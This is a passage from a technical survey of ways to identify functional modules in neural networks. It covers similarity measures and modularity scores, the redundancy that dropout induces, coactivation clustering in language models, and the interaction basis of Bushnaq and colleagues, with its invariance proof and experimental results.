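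For a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the two downstream measures are closely related. Let J be the output Jacobian ∂y/∂h, p the vector of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and diag(p) the matrix with p on its diagonal. Then the matrix of second derivatives on one input is

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Output sensitivity uses the same expression without the middle matrix. That matrix is close to zero when one class has almost all the probability, so the Hessian mostly reflects inputs where the probability is spread over several classes.

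Each similarity also has a normalized form:

Ŝᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ)

A small lower limit on the denominator prevents division by zero. The normalized values lie between 0 and 1, and for covariance they are the absolute correlations. Lange and colleagues normalized the measures so that a few highly variable units would not dominate a layer's score. But they also cite an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that covariance is more meaningful than correlation, because the directions of greatest variation in the activations affect learning. They therefore used both normalized and unnormalized forms, which gives eight measures. The normalized forms also ignore the scale of each unit, which matters when units are rescaled.

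The measures can give different results even for two units. For example, a network can compute |x| by adding h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The two units serve a shared function, but they are never active at the same time. If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, their correlation is −0.6, because one is always zero when the other is active, so their normalized covariance similarity is 0.6. Their input sensitivity is 0, because no small change in x changes both. Their normalized output sensitivity is 1, because raising either unit's activation raises the output by the same amount. Of these three measures, only output sensitivity fully reflects the shared function.

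### From similarities to groups

For each of the eight measures, Lange and colleagues search for the partition with the highest modularity score Q. They cannot check every partition, so they use an approximate two-step method. The first step starts with all units in one group. It subtracts the null model's predicted similarities from the actual ones, then splits the group according to the signs of the entries in the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. If the split raises Q, the method keeps it and tries to split each part again.

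The second step repeatedly picks a unit at random and computes Q for moving it to each existing group or to a new one. It then chooses among these options at random, strongly favoring high Q. An occasional move that lowers Q lets the search leave a partition that no single move can improve. The method keeps the best partition it finds. Lange and colleagues found that both steps helped find high values of Q.

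A simple count of groups would give a group with one unit the same weight as a group with fifty. Lange and colleagues instead take rᵢ, the fraction of units in group i, and compute

number of groups = exp(−sum over i of rᵢ log rᵢ)

The count of groups takes their sizes into account, so two groups of 32 units count as 2, while groups of 63 and 1 count as about 1.08. In layers of 64 units, the search rarely found more than six groups. Training had little effect on this number, which Lange and colleagues think suggests that it reflects the MNIST images more than what the networks learned. They also warn that the modularity score Q is only a proxy for modular design, since its null model was made for random connections in graphs.

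### What regularization does to Q

Lange and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST with three kinds of regularization: dropout, weight decay (a penalty on the squares of the weights), and an L1 penalty (on their absolute values). They varied one kind at a time, always keeping at least a very small amount of weight decay to stop the weights from growing without limit.

| Hidden layers | Weight decay | L1 penalty | Dropout probability | Networks per setting |
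|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 64 units | 9 values, 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ | 7 values, 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | 14 values, 0.05 to 0.7 | 9 |
| 2 layers of 256 units | 5 values, same range | 4 values, same range | 6 values, 0.1 to 0.6 | 3 |
| 5 layers of 64 units | 5 values, same range | 4 values, same range | 6 values, 0.1 to 0.6 | 3 |

The preprint covers only the networks in the first row. For that version, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, discarded 21 with less than 80 per cent test accuracy, and compared the remaining 249 with 500 untrained networks. The published version adds the wider and deeper networks and uses 100 untrained networks of each architecture for comparison. In both versions, they computed the similarities on images not used in training.

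Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. They expected weight decay to have almost no effect, because the sum of squared weights doesn't change under rotation, while modularity depends on the axes. They thought an L1 penalty would raise Q by removing connections between subnetworks. They also expected the eight measures to give broadly similar results.

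All four were wrong to some degree. In the small networks, dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Weight decay also raised Q. Their reasoning about rotation left out the ReLU, which gives each layer a privileged basis, so training can still favour some axes over others. The L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect, similar to that of weight decay, possibly because both left about the same share of weights close to zero.

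The results varied somewhat with width and depth. In the networks with 256 units per layer, dropout still raised Q, but its advantage over the penalties was much smaller. A stronger L1 penalty now raised Q for the downstream measures, as Lange and colleagues had expected, but a slightly larger penalty made the networks fail at the task. In the five-layer networks, dropout's advantage was greater than in the small networks, at least for upstream measures. The effect was strongest in early layers for upstream measures and in late layers for downstream measures.

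### Why dropout produces near-copies

Q can rise because a layer divides into more groups or because the contrast between groups gets sharper. Dropout barely changed the number of groups, so Lange and colleagues attribute the rise in Q to sharper contrast. They think the units within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that the next layer still gets the information when one drops out. They add that this redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

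A short calculation shows why dropout favours copies. Suppose the units in the last hidden layer contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to a single output, which is their sum plus a bias. Dropout keeps each unit with probability p and divides the activations it keeps by p, so that each unit's average contribution stays the same. The expected squared error on an input is then

squared error without dropout + ((1 − p)/p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

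If one unit contributes c, its term in the second bracket is c². If two identical units contribute c/2 each, their terms add up to 2 × (c/2)² = c²/2, and for m identical units contributing c/m each, the sum is c²/m. Replacing one unit with several copies that share its contribution therefore lowers the expected loss without changing what the network computes when dropout is off.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derive this penalty and show its effect in experiments. In one, they fitted networks with 1,000 hidden units to a one-dimensional curve. Without dropout, the units' incoming weights stayed close to their random initial values, whereas with dropout they changed a great deal and those not near zero gathered in a few directions. Noise from very small training batches did not have this effect. Dropout also reduced the share of units with clearly distinct incoming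 weights in ResNet-18, a much larger image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

If two ReLU units have incoming weights and biases that point in the same direction, their activations are proportional on every input and their correlation is 1. Dropout can cluster weights in this way, which fits its large effect on the upstream measures. Zhang and Xu's formal result on this clustering isn't a complete proof for the networks of Lange and colleagues, because it covers only networks with one hidden layer, one-dimensional inputs and squared error. They also note that a network trained with dropout on a single data point shows no such clustering.

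One can also make copies by hand. Split h₁ in the small network from earlier into two units, h₁ and h₃, with the same incoming weights and half the outgoing weights:

h₁ = h₃ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(4x₂ − x₁)

y₁ = 2h₁ + 2h₃ + h₂, y₂ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₃ + 4h₂

For the input (2, 1), the activations of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 7, 2 and 7, and the output is still (30, 15). The split leaves the output unchanged for every other input too, but the layer now contains a pair of units with a normalized similarity of 1 under all four measures. If the original network has an idle third unit, the split can use it, so the architecture also stays the same.

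Splitting one unit doesn't raise the highest Q in such a small layer. The normalized output sensitivity between h₂ and each copy is 8/17, or about 0.47. The best partition still puts all three units in one group, which gives a Q of 0. If h₂ is split as well, the partition into two pairs of copies has a Q of about 0.015.

The effect is much larger in a wide layer of units that have little in common. Take 64 units in which every two have a similarity of 0.01. All pairs are equally similar, so no grouping is better than chance and the highest Q is 0. Now split every unit into two. Each of the 128 units has a similarity of 1 to its copy and 0.01 to each of the other 126 units, so the partition into 64 pairs has

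Q = 1/(1 + 126 × 0.01) − 1/64 ≈ 0.43

Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weight graphs of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. Exact copies alone don't make the small network more clusterable, since splitting both hidden units leaves the n-cut at 0.4. If redundancy is the explanation, it must work less directly.

Defining a module as units that do the same job leads to this problem. Under that definition, ten copies of one unit form a perfect module, though an engineer would call nine of them spares. The two units that compute |x| are closer to a module in the ordinary sense, because each does a different part of one computation.

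### Two ways to divide the same layer

The eight scores would matter less if the measures at least agreed on which units belong together. A network with four hidden units shows why they may not. It takes two positive inputs and computes their sum and their difference:

h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x₁), h₃ = h₄ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₃, y₂ = h₂ − h₄

If the inputs are uncorrelated, both upstream measures group h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, because the units in each pair respond to the same input. Output sensitivity groups h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₄, because the units in each pair affect the same output. Each partition has a Q of 0.5 under the similarity that produced it and −0.5 under the other. The weight graph supports both groupings equally. It is a ring of eight equally strong edges with four equally good ways to cut it in half, and two match the upstream grouping while two match the downstream grouping.

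Lange and colleagues found a similar conflict in trained networks. For each layer of each network, they compared the partitions from all eight measures, using a score between 0 and 1 that is high when one partition predicts the other well. Partitions from two upstream measures usually agreed, as did partitions from two downstream measures, but upstream and downstream partitions agreed little with each other. Normalization made little difference, and the choice between covariance-like and sensitivity measures made a moderate difference. The same division between upstream and downstream measures appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

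A reviewer suggested that a layer might have many different partitions with nearly the same Q, so two searches could return different partitions even if the underlying similarities closely matched. To check this, the published version takes the best partition for one measure, scores it with the similarities of another, does the same in reverse, and averages the two values. This test confirmed the overall pattern.

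The families already disagree in untrained networks. This is expected, because each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are initialized independently at random, so what a unit responds to is unrelated to what it affects. Training increased the agreement only slightly.

Much of the agreement among the downstream measures is already present before training, and the formula for the Hessian helps explain why. An untrained network typically gives the ten digits similar probabilities. The matrix between Jᵀ and J then does little more than remove any change that all ten outputs share and divide the result by ten, so the Hessian and the output sensitivity are similar up to scale. By contrast, the agreement among the upstream measures emerges only with training. It is weak when regularization is weak and grows as regularization gets stronger.

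MNIST may not be the best task for finding a match between the two families. Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that the task has a meaningful modular solution, and that the families may agree better in larger networks or on more structured tasks. Their result still rules out treating the two kinds of similarity as interchangeable.

Some evidence suggests a similar gap in language models. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), study features, which are directions in activation space that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the same word and on similar texts about the colour green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When they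 asked for the hexadecimal value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when inhibited. The language model Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that mattered. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the features that each one feeds into improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. These results are preliminary and come from a small sample, and the ranking was still far from reliable. The results suggest that similar responses are a weak guide to similar effects, even in much larger networks than those of Lange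 and colleagues.

### Correlated inputs and separate computations

Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two entirely separate sets of units, so it is as modular as a network can be. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts will be correlated, and so will the units that compute them. For example, if every duck casts one shadow and trees cast the rest, and the numbers of ducks and tree shadows vary independently with equal variance, the correlation between the two counts is about 0.71. A covariance measure could then put the duck counter and the shadow counter in the same group.

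A defender of covariance can reply that the two counters do carry much of the same information on these pictures, but the grouping then reflects the pictures as much as the network. Adding pictures of ducks on overcast days would lower the correlation without changing any weights.

The objection is weaker against the gradient measures. If the duck counter depends on pixels that show ducks and the shadow counter on pixels that show shadows, changing one set of pixels affects only one counter, so the input sensitivity between them is close to zero. Output sensitivity is also zero if the counters feed separate outputs. But gradients only describe the effect of very small changes around the inputs in the dataset, and input sensitivity would still link the two counters if both used the outline of the duck.

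A more ambitious reply is to measure how much information one part of the network sends to another. The usual measure of shared information is mutual information. For two units B and C with a finite number of possible values b and c, it is

I(B; C) = sum over b and c of P(b, c) × log₂[P(b, c) / (P(b)P(c))]

Mutual information does not solve the problem by itself. If B and C each copy the same random bit A, they have one bit of mutual information even if there is no connection between them. Subtracting the information that they both share with the input doesn't work either. In a feedforward network, the input determines the value of every unit, so any information B and C have in common is also shared with the input, and the subtraction always leaves zero. For example, if B divides the input by three and C adds B's result to the input, C uses B's output, but the corrected measure is still zero.

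One proposed solution is to intervene. First run the network normally on the training data and record how often B takes each value. Then run it again, but force B to take values drawn from that same distribution, regardless of the input. Write P(c | do(B = b)) for the probability that C has the value c when B is forced to have the value b. The proposed measure is

I(B → C) = sum over b and c of P(b) × P(c | do(B = b)) × log₂[P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)]

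If B and C separately copy the same bit, forcing B to change has no effect on C, so the measure is zero. If C copies B instead, the measure is one bit. The measure is also zero for the duck and shadow counters, because no path leads from one to the other.

The formula came with no proof and no test on trained networks. The argument for it rests on intuition and a thought experiment with coin tosses, and it fails in a simple case. Let A be a random bit, let B copy A, and let C be 1 only when A and B differ. In normal runs, C is always 0. If we intervene to set B independently of A, C is 1 half the time, whichever value B has. If P(c) comes from the normal runs, the measure is infinite, because the intervention makes C take a value that never occurs in those runs. If P(c) comes from the intervention runs, the measure is zero, although changing B changes C on every input.

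The measure is also difficult to use in practice. Real activations are continuous, so one has to sort them into a limited number of bins. It is unclear how to treat modules that span several layers and send information both ways. The measure also needs a further step to become a modularity score. One idea is to find the division of the network into two parts that exchange the least information, and compare that minimum with the average over all divisions. Even 64 units allow about 9 × 10¹⁸ divisions into two groups, so one could only sample them.

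The proposal also departs from the idea that a module is a set of similar units. Two units in the same layer of a feedforward network can't influence each other, so the measure is zero for every such pair, even exact copies. Like the weight graph, the proposal defines modules as parts that communicate mostly within themselves, but it measures communication by its effects rather than by the size of the weights.

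### Functional groups in language models

Most of the recent attempts to find functional groups in language models use coactivation, the tendency of units or features to be active on the same texts. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The paper sorts neurons from all layers into groups and simultaneously sorts the texts into matching groups. Each neuron and each text belongs to exactly one group.

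Their method first averages the absolute activation of every neuron over the words of each text and puts all neurons on a common scale. It then searches for the grouping of neurons and texts that maximizes the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own group, multiplied by a balance score that is low if any group is very small. Without this score, the search could put nearly everything in one large group. The method moves one neuron at a time to whichever group raises the product most, then does the same with the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

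The resulting groups have recognizable topics, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With ten groups, the 3-billion-parameter model had one for programming, which split into more specialized groups when the number was raised to twenty. To test the groups, Yu and colleagues averaged each group's activation on a text and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from these averages. With fifteen groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent using groups from the best of the other clustering methods they tried.

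This shows that the groups carry information about topics, but not that each group does a separate job. One neuron might respond to indentation and another to variable names, and both would be active on computer programs. This is the same problem as with the ducks and the shadows. Yu and colleagues also show that each group is most active on its own texts, but their method chose the groups for that property. The number of groups is also a choice, and the balance score discourages very uneven groups even if the model's real division of labour is uneven.

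*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models (2025)* borrows methods from brain imaging, treating the outputs of neurons like the signals in a brain scan and extracting networks of neurons from them. To check whether the same networks recur, it compares them with networks from another 100 samples. Two networks count as reasonably similar if they share more than a fifth of the neurons in the two combined, counting each neuron once. Two networks of 100 neurons each would need to share at least 34.

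Another approach is to group features instead of neurons. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) clusters features using both the similarity of their activations across a collection of sentences and the layers they come from. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links features in different layers that are active together, removes features that are active too often, and treats each remaining connected piece of the graph as a module. It then ablates some modules and amplifies others to see whether the model's answers change, which is a more direct test than checking whether activations predict a topic.

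Coactivation can also help group pieces of a model's weights. The clustering algorithm in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) merges groups step by step and stops when the total description length is at its minimum, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the number of groups in advance. The result still depends partly on the choice of a coactivation threshold.

Some methods also consider effects. *ADAG* (2026) gives each cluster of neurons two descriptions, one of the input words that activate it and one of the output words that it promotes or suppresses. In its illustration, a cluster that responds to Dallas and promotes Texas and Texan cities gets the label "Texas". Keeping the two descriptions separate lets readers see when a cluster's upstream and downstream sides don't match.

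*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output. It first tests whether this method recovers neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to arithmetic in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They had found 28 neurons that take part in addition, some of which also help with questions about hours, months and weekdays. Averaged over 256 prompts for each task, the gradient method recovered 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Gradients can therefore find many of the neurons that a more compute-intensive causal analysis had identified, although they missed more than a third of those for plain addition. Finding groups in a large collection of text is harder because the tasks are not known in advance, and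 the paper proposes to follow that search with direct causal tests.

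## The case for choosing the basis first, from activations and Jacobians

Most of the measures so far sort units into groups by their connections or their behaviour. In their paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that units may be the wrong things to sort. Neurons often respond to many unrelated inputs, and the circuits that researchers trace in networks rarely have clear boundaries. They attribute this partly to the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a description in terms of weights and units contains a lot that is irrelevant to the computation.

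They therefore propose first choosing new coordinates for each layer, which should depend only on what the network computes on the data. One then measures how strongly the coordinates of neighbouring layers interact, and looks for modules in the graph of these interactions.

### Directions that do no work

On each input, a weight affects the output through the activation it multiplies and the derivative of the output with respect to the sum it adds to. If the activations satisfy a linear relation on all the data, some weights can change without affecting the output on that data. For example, if h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every input, we can add any number t to the weights from h₁ and h₂ into a unit of the next layer and subtract t from the weight from h₃. Each such relation frees one weight for every unit in the next layer. Weights that only affect directions that don't influence the output can also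 change freely, though possibly only by small amounts.

A linear relation among the activations gives the activation matrix G a zero eigenvalue, and an ignored direction gives the sensitivity matrix M one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for coordinates in which G and M are both diagonal, so that they can drop the directions with zero eigenvalues. They derive G and M by approximating the curvature of the loss, assuming that activations and derivatives can be averaged separately and that each direction of curvature belongs to a single layer. They call these assumptions strong, but the invariance of the resulting basis does not depend on them.

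### Building the interaction basis

The construction starts by writing G = UᵀDU, where U is a rotation and the diagonal matrix D holds the eigenvalues. Drop the directions whose eigenvalue is zero, and divide each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue:

h̃ = D^(−1/2)Uh

This step is known as whitening. The activation matrix is now the identity, so all directions have the same average squared activation. By the rule for changing coordinates, the sensitivity matrix has become

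M̃ = D^(1/2)UMUᵀD^(1/2)

Next, write M̃ = VᵀΛV, with V a rotation and Λ diagonal, and rotate the whitened activations by V. This makes the sensitivity matrix diagonal. It does not spoil the first step, because a rotation leaves the identity matrix as it is. Finally, drop the directions with eigenvalue zero in Λ and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue:

ĥ = Λ^(1/2)VD^(−1/2)Uh

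These coordinates are the interaction basis, in which M is the identity and G is Λ. Small changes of equal size in any direction have the same average effect on the output, so a coordinate's average squared activation shows how much it matters.

Take the small network from the first section, with a dataset of two inputs, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its hidden activations are (7, 2) and (2, 7). G has 26.5 on the diagonal and 14 off it, and M has 17 and 8. The interaction basis is

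ĥ₁ = 5(h₁ + h₂)/√2, ĥ₂ = 3(h₁ − h₂)/√2

with average squares of 1,012.5 and 112.5. Both coordinates use both units, although the weight graph put the two units in separate groups.

The example also shows how much the basis depends on the data. On these two inputs, the crossing weights cancel and the network multiplies each input by 15. Separating x₁ from x₂ would have divided the computation as cleanly as separating their sum from their difference. The method gave the sum and the difference because of how the two inputs vary together in the dataset.

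### Why the basis is invariant

Suppose a change of coordinates or weights turns the activations h into Ah, for any invertible matrix A. As the first section showed, G becomes AGAᵀ and M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. In their product, the factors Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel:

(AGAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹) = A(GM)A⁻¹

If v is an eigenvector of GM with eigenvalue λ, then

A(GM)A⁻¹(Av) = A(GM)v = λAv

So Av is an eigenvector of the new product, with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvectors move with the activations.

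The directions of the interaction basis are these eigenvectors. Write C for the whole transformation, so that ĥ = Ch. In the new coordinates G is Λ and M is the identity, so their product is Λ and C(GM)C⁻¹ = Λ. The columns of C⁻¹ are therefore eigenvectors of GM. If all the eigenvalues differ, this determines each column up to its length, and the requirement that M become the identity determines the length up to a sign. After the change, the matrix CA⁻¹ meets the same requirements for the new G and M. Applied to the new activations, it gives

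CA⁻¹(Ah) = Ch = ĥ

Every coordinate has the same value on every input as before, except that its sign may have flipped. If the analyst has dropped idle directions, the argument applies to those that remain. Bushnaq and colleagues reach the same result slightly differently. They first whiten, which removes everything about A except a rotation, and then diagonalize M, which removes the rotation.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the eigenvectors of G alone, lacks this property. In the example, the first principal component gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight. Rescaling h₁ by a factor of 10 makes the first principal component almost entirely h₁, but leaves the eigenvalues of GM at 1,012.5 and 112.5.

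The proof fails when two eigenvalues are equal, because any rotation of the corresponding coordinates then also meets the requirements. If a network contains two identical modules that work on independent inputs with the same statistics, every eigenvalue occurs at least twice, once in each module, and the method may return coordinates that mix the modules. Exact ties are unlikely in trained networks, but when eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different sample of data can rotate the axes by a large angle.

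Correlated inputs can also mix separate modules. If two modules have no connections between them, M has no entries linking them, but G does when their activations are correlated, and so does the product GM. The duck and shadow counts from the previous section can therefore end up in shared coordinates, even though separate units compute them.

In a ReLU layer, the proof covers far more changes than other weights can undo. But it doesn't cover every freedom in the weights, because the interaction basis doesn't address the additional freedom among ReLU units that switch on for the same inputs.

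### The same algebra in control engineering

Engineers have used this construction for decades to simplify models of physical systems. The inputs to a linear control system change its internal state, which can be observed only through the outputs. One matrix, the controllability gramian P, measures how strongly the inputs drive each direction of the state. Another, the observability gramian Q, measures how strongly each direction affects the outputs. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese derive coordinates in which P and Q are equal and diagonal. The diagonal entries are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, which are the same in all coordinates. Balanced truncation drops the directions where these entries are small. In *Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series*, Corbin and Kramer (2026) trace the method to Moore's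 1981 work.

Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, replace the two gramians with matrices that have the same form as G and M, and show that these matrices transform in the same way. They also give a reason to rank directions by the eigenvalues of GM. If the states are normally distributed and we keep only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, the average squared error in the output is at most the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. No other choice of the same number of directions gives a smaller bound. In the small network, dropping the difference coordinate loses 112.5 out of an average squared output of 1,125.

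The motivation was that PCA can discard directions that have little variance but large effects, which are common in some fluid flows. A trained network could have such directions too. But the bound only concerns how well a few directions preserve the output, so it doesn't show that those directions make good modules.

A basis can also come from the weights alone. *Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which splits it into a rotation, a separate scaling of each coordinate, and another rotation. Its graph links the output directions of one layer to the input directions of the next, with edge weights equal to the squared overlaps. In a small MNIST network, removing the less important directions changed test accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

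Their graph can be computed without data but ignores the nonlinearity between layers. It stays the same when one multiplies an entire weight matrix by a positive number or rotates the coordinates between two layers, even though such a rotation generally changes the function of a ReLU network. Rescaling a single ReLU unit and compensating in the next layer preserves the function, but can change the graph because it changes the singular vectors of the weight matrices on both sides.

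### The local version and linear networks

The basis described so far uses derivatives of the final output. The *Local Interaction Basis* paper by Bushnaq and colleagues mostly uses derivatives of the next layer instead, which take less compute. The method starts with the principal components of the last layer and works backwards. At each layer, the Jacobian describes how the new coordinates of the next layer depend on the current activations. The order matters because the next layer's new coordinates are already invariant. If the Jacobian used the next layer's original units, rescaling one of them would change the current layer's M.

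In a network without nonlinearities, the local method reduces every layer to a singular value decomposition. Let h′ be the whitened activations of the layer before the output, and write the output as y = W′h′. Decompose W′ as PSQᵀ, where P and Q are rotations and S is diagonal. Because h′ is white, the activation matrix of the output is

W′W′ᵀ = PS²Pᵀ

The principal components of the output are therefore Pᵀy = SQᵀh′. Their Jacobian with respect to h′ is SQᵀ, so M is QS²Qᵀ and its eigenvectors are the columns of Q. Rotating h′ by Qᵀ and multiplying by the square roots of the eigenvalues gives SQᵀh′ again, so each new coordinate of the hidden layer equals one principal component of the output and has no effect on the others. The same calculation works for each earlier layer.

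In this basis, every linear network splits into separate chains, one for each independent direction that reaches the output, regardless of its task or how dense its weights are. This correctly describes a linear map, but it means that a high modularity score for a nearly linear network is little evidence of specialization.

Nonlinear layers are harder to decompose. For a single input, the singular vectors of the Jacobian give the sparsest possible interactions. For a whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues combine the Jacobians from all inputs and describe the resulting basis as a guess.

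They then measure the interactions with integrated gradients. For coordinate j in one layer and coordinate i in the next, the interaction on one input is

Aᵢⱼ = ĥⱼ × average of ∂Fᵢ/∂ĥⱼ along the straight line from 0 to ĥ

where F is the function that computes the next layer. The edge between i and j is the square root of the average of Aᵢⱼ² over the data. Squaring first means that positive and negative effects on different inputs cannot cancel, as they can in the output sensitivity of Lange and colleagues.

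### Modules and free directions

The rule for finding modules in this graph comes from an argument about why training might produce them. It uses singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings with a loss below ε. The learning coefficient is

λ = ε × (d/dε) log V(ε)

Bushnaq and colleagues measure the loss by how much the outputs differ from the original network's, and treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters. In simple cases, 2λ is the number of weights minus the number that can vary freely. The theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low λ.

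Two parameters that can each vary without changing the loss cannot always vary together. If the loss is w₁², changing w₂ and w₃ together has no effect on it, so there are two free parameters. If the loss is w₁²w₂², either weight can vary while the other is zero, but not both at once. The values of w₁ and w₂ that give zero loss form a cross, and only one of the two parameters counts as free.

If two modules never interact, their free directions cannot interfere, so the total number is the sum of the two. If the second module uses a few variables from the first, a change to the first module's weights is guaranteed not to affect the second only if it leaves those variables unchanged. Each shared variable therefore adds a constraint on the free directions and can reduce their number. Other things being equal, modular networks should then have fewer effective parameters, and training should favour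 them.

The penalty for a shared variable depends on the weight w that connects it to the other module. If w is below √ε, the connection is too weak to show up in the loss at cutoff ε. For w between √ε and 1, the penalty is proportional to log(w/√ε). With ε = 0.0001, the threshold √ε is 0.01, so a connection of strength 1 is 100 times the threshold and one of strength 0.1 is 10 times the threshold. Since log 100 is twice log 10, two of the weaker connections add the same penalty as one of the stronger. In the n-cut, their combined weight would be only a fifth of the stronger connection's.

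The resulting rule is to choose the partition that minimizes the sum of log(w/√ε) over the connections between modules. As with the n-cut, putting everything in one module gives zero, so the rule needs a further condition to be useful. The *Local Interaction Basis* paper uses the modularity score Q, with edges

log(edge strength / smallest edge needed for high accuracy)

The Leiden algorithm then searches for the partition with the highest Q. Unless eigenvalues are equal, the score is also invariant, because the edges connect invariant coordinates and sign changes do not affect the edges.

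The argument rests on several assumptions, most of which Bushnaq and colleagues state. The logarithmic formula treats the shared variables as independent constraints, each of which would remove the same number of free directions at full strength. The comparison also holds the weights between modules fixed, and changing those weights might free further directions in a non-modular network. A modular solution with low loss may not exist, or there may be many more solutions without modules. Nobody has a general way to choose ε. Singular learning theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner with unlimited data, so applying it to ordinary training requires a further assumption. The rule is a reasonable first guess at how to weigh interactions, and its value depends on whether it finds modules in practice.

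### Tests on small networks and language models

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the local interaction basis with PCA. To measure sparsity, they removed the weakest edges from the graph and counted how many edges the network needed to perform almost as well as before.

| Network | Where the local interaction basis needed fewer edges than PCA |
|---|---|
| Modular addition, across the attention layer | all 5 models |
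| Modular addition, across the MLP layer | 3 of 5 models |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | every layer of all 5 models |
| TinyStories-1M | the attention and MLP layers |
| GPT2-small | some early attention layers and most MLP layers, by a small and noisy margin |

Modular addition is a good test because researchers already know roughly how transformers do it. The transformer represents the two numbers as waves of several frequencies and combines them so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer. A good method should therefore find one module for each frequency. In one of the five models, the groups mostly separated the three most important frequencies, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this model and tuned a clustering setting for it. The groups were less clear in the other models, and they conclude that the algorithm does not find modules reliably.

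The new basis did help to remove directions that seemed to have no effect on later layers. In the layer between attention and the MLP, the five models had 14 such principal components, compared with three such coordinates in the new basis. The new coordinates were no easier to interpret than the principal components. Leaving out one unusual model, 61 of the top coordinates were almost entirely a single wave, compared with 63 of the top principal components. Using derivatives of the final output instead made little difference. In the one model with reported figures, that version needed 131 and 82 edges across the two layers, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version.

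The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had two hidden layers of 60 units and classified only 47 to 48 per cent of the images correctly. In one of them, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to preserve this accuracy, out of 3,600 possible edges between the hidden layers. A single coordinate in each layer largely separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The coordinate in the last layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly with a probability of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the full network.

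For each image, they also set this coordinate to its average value for the correct category, animal or vehicle, and accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses the coordinate to distinguish animals from vehicles, but it concerns only one direction, not a partition into modules.

The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, an increase they consider relatively large. The first four coordinates mostly tracked a word's position in the text, and few of the others had a clear meaning. The researchers found no evidence of modules in the graphs.

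They suspect that language models have more features than a layer has dimensions. But they also used much less data to compute the basis for GPT2-small than for the smaller TinyStories model, where the gains were more consistent. The basis might also fail to give the sparsest interactions in strongly nonlinear layers, or the models might not be very modular. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

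### More features than dimensions

A layer with d units has at most d coordinates in the interaction basis. A network can nevertheless store more than d features if few are active at once, an arrangement known as superposition. Take three inputs of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0, each equally often. A linear layer with two units represents them by three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, and three ReLU outputs read them back:

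h = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + x₃u₃, yᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h)

When the first input is on, the first output is 1. The other two sums are −½, so the ReLU sets those outputs to zero. The network copies three inputs to three outputs without mixing them, so one could reasonably say it has three modules.

The interaction basis cannot find the three features. G and M each equal half the identity matrix, so GM is a quarter of the identity. Its two eigenvalues are equal, so they don't single out any pair of perpendicular axes. No other choice of axes would help, because two coordinates cannot give three features one axis each. The failure comes from choosing a basis, not from invariance, since a basis can divide a layer into at most as many parts as the layer has dimensions.

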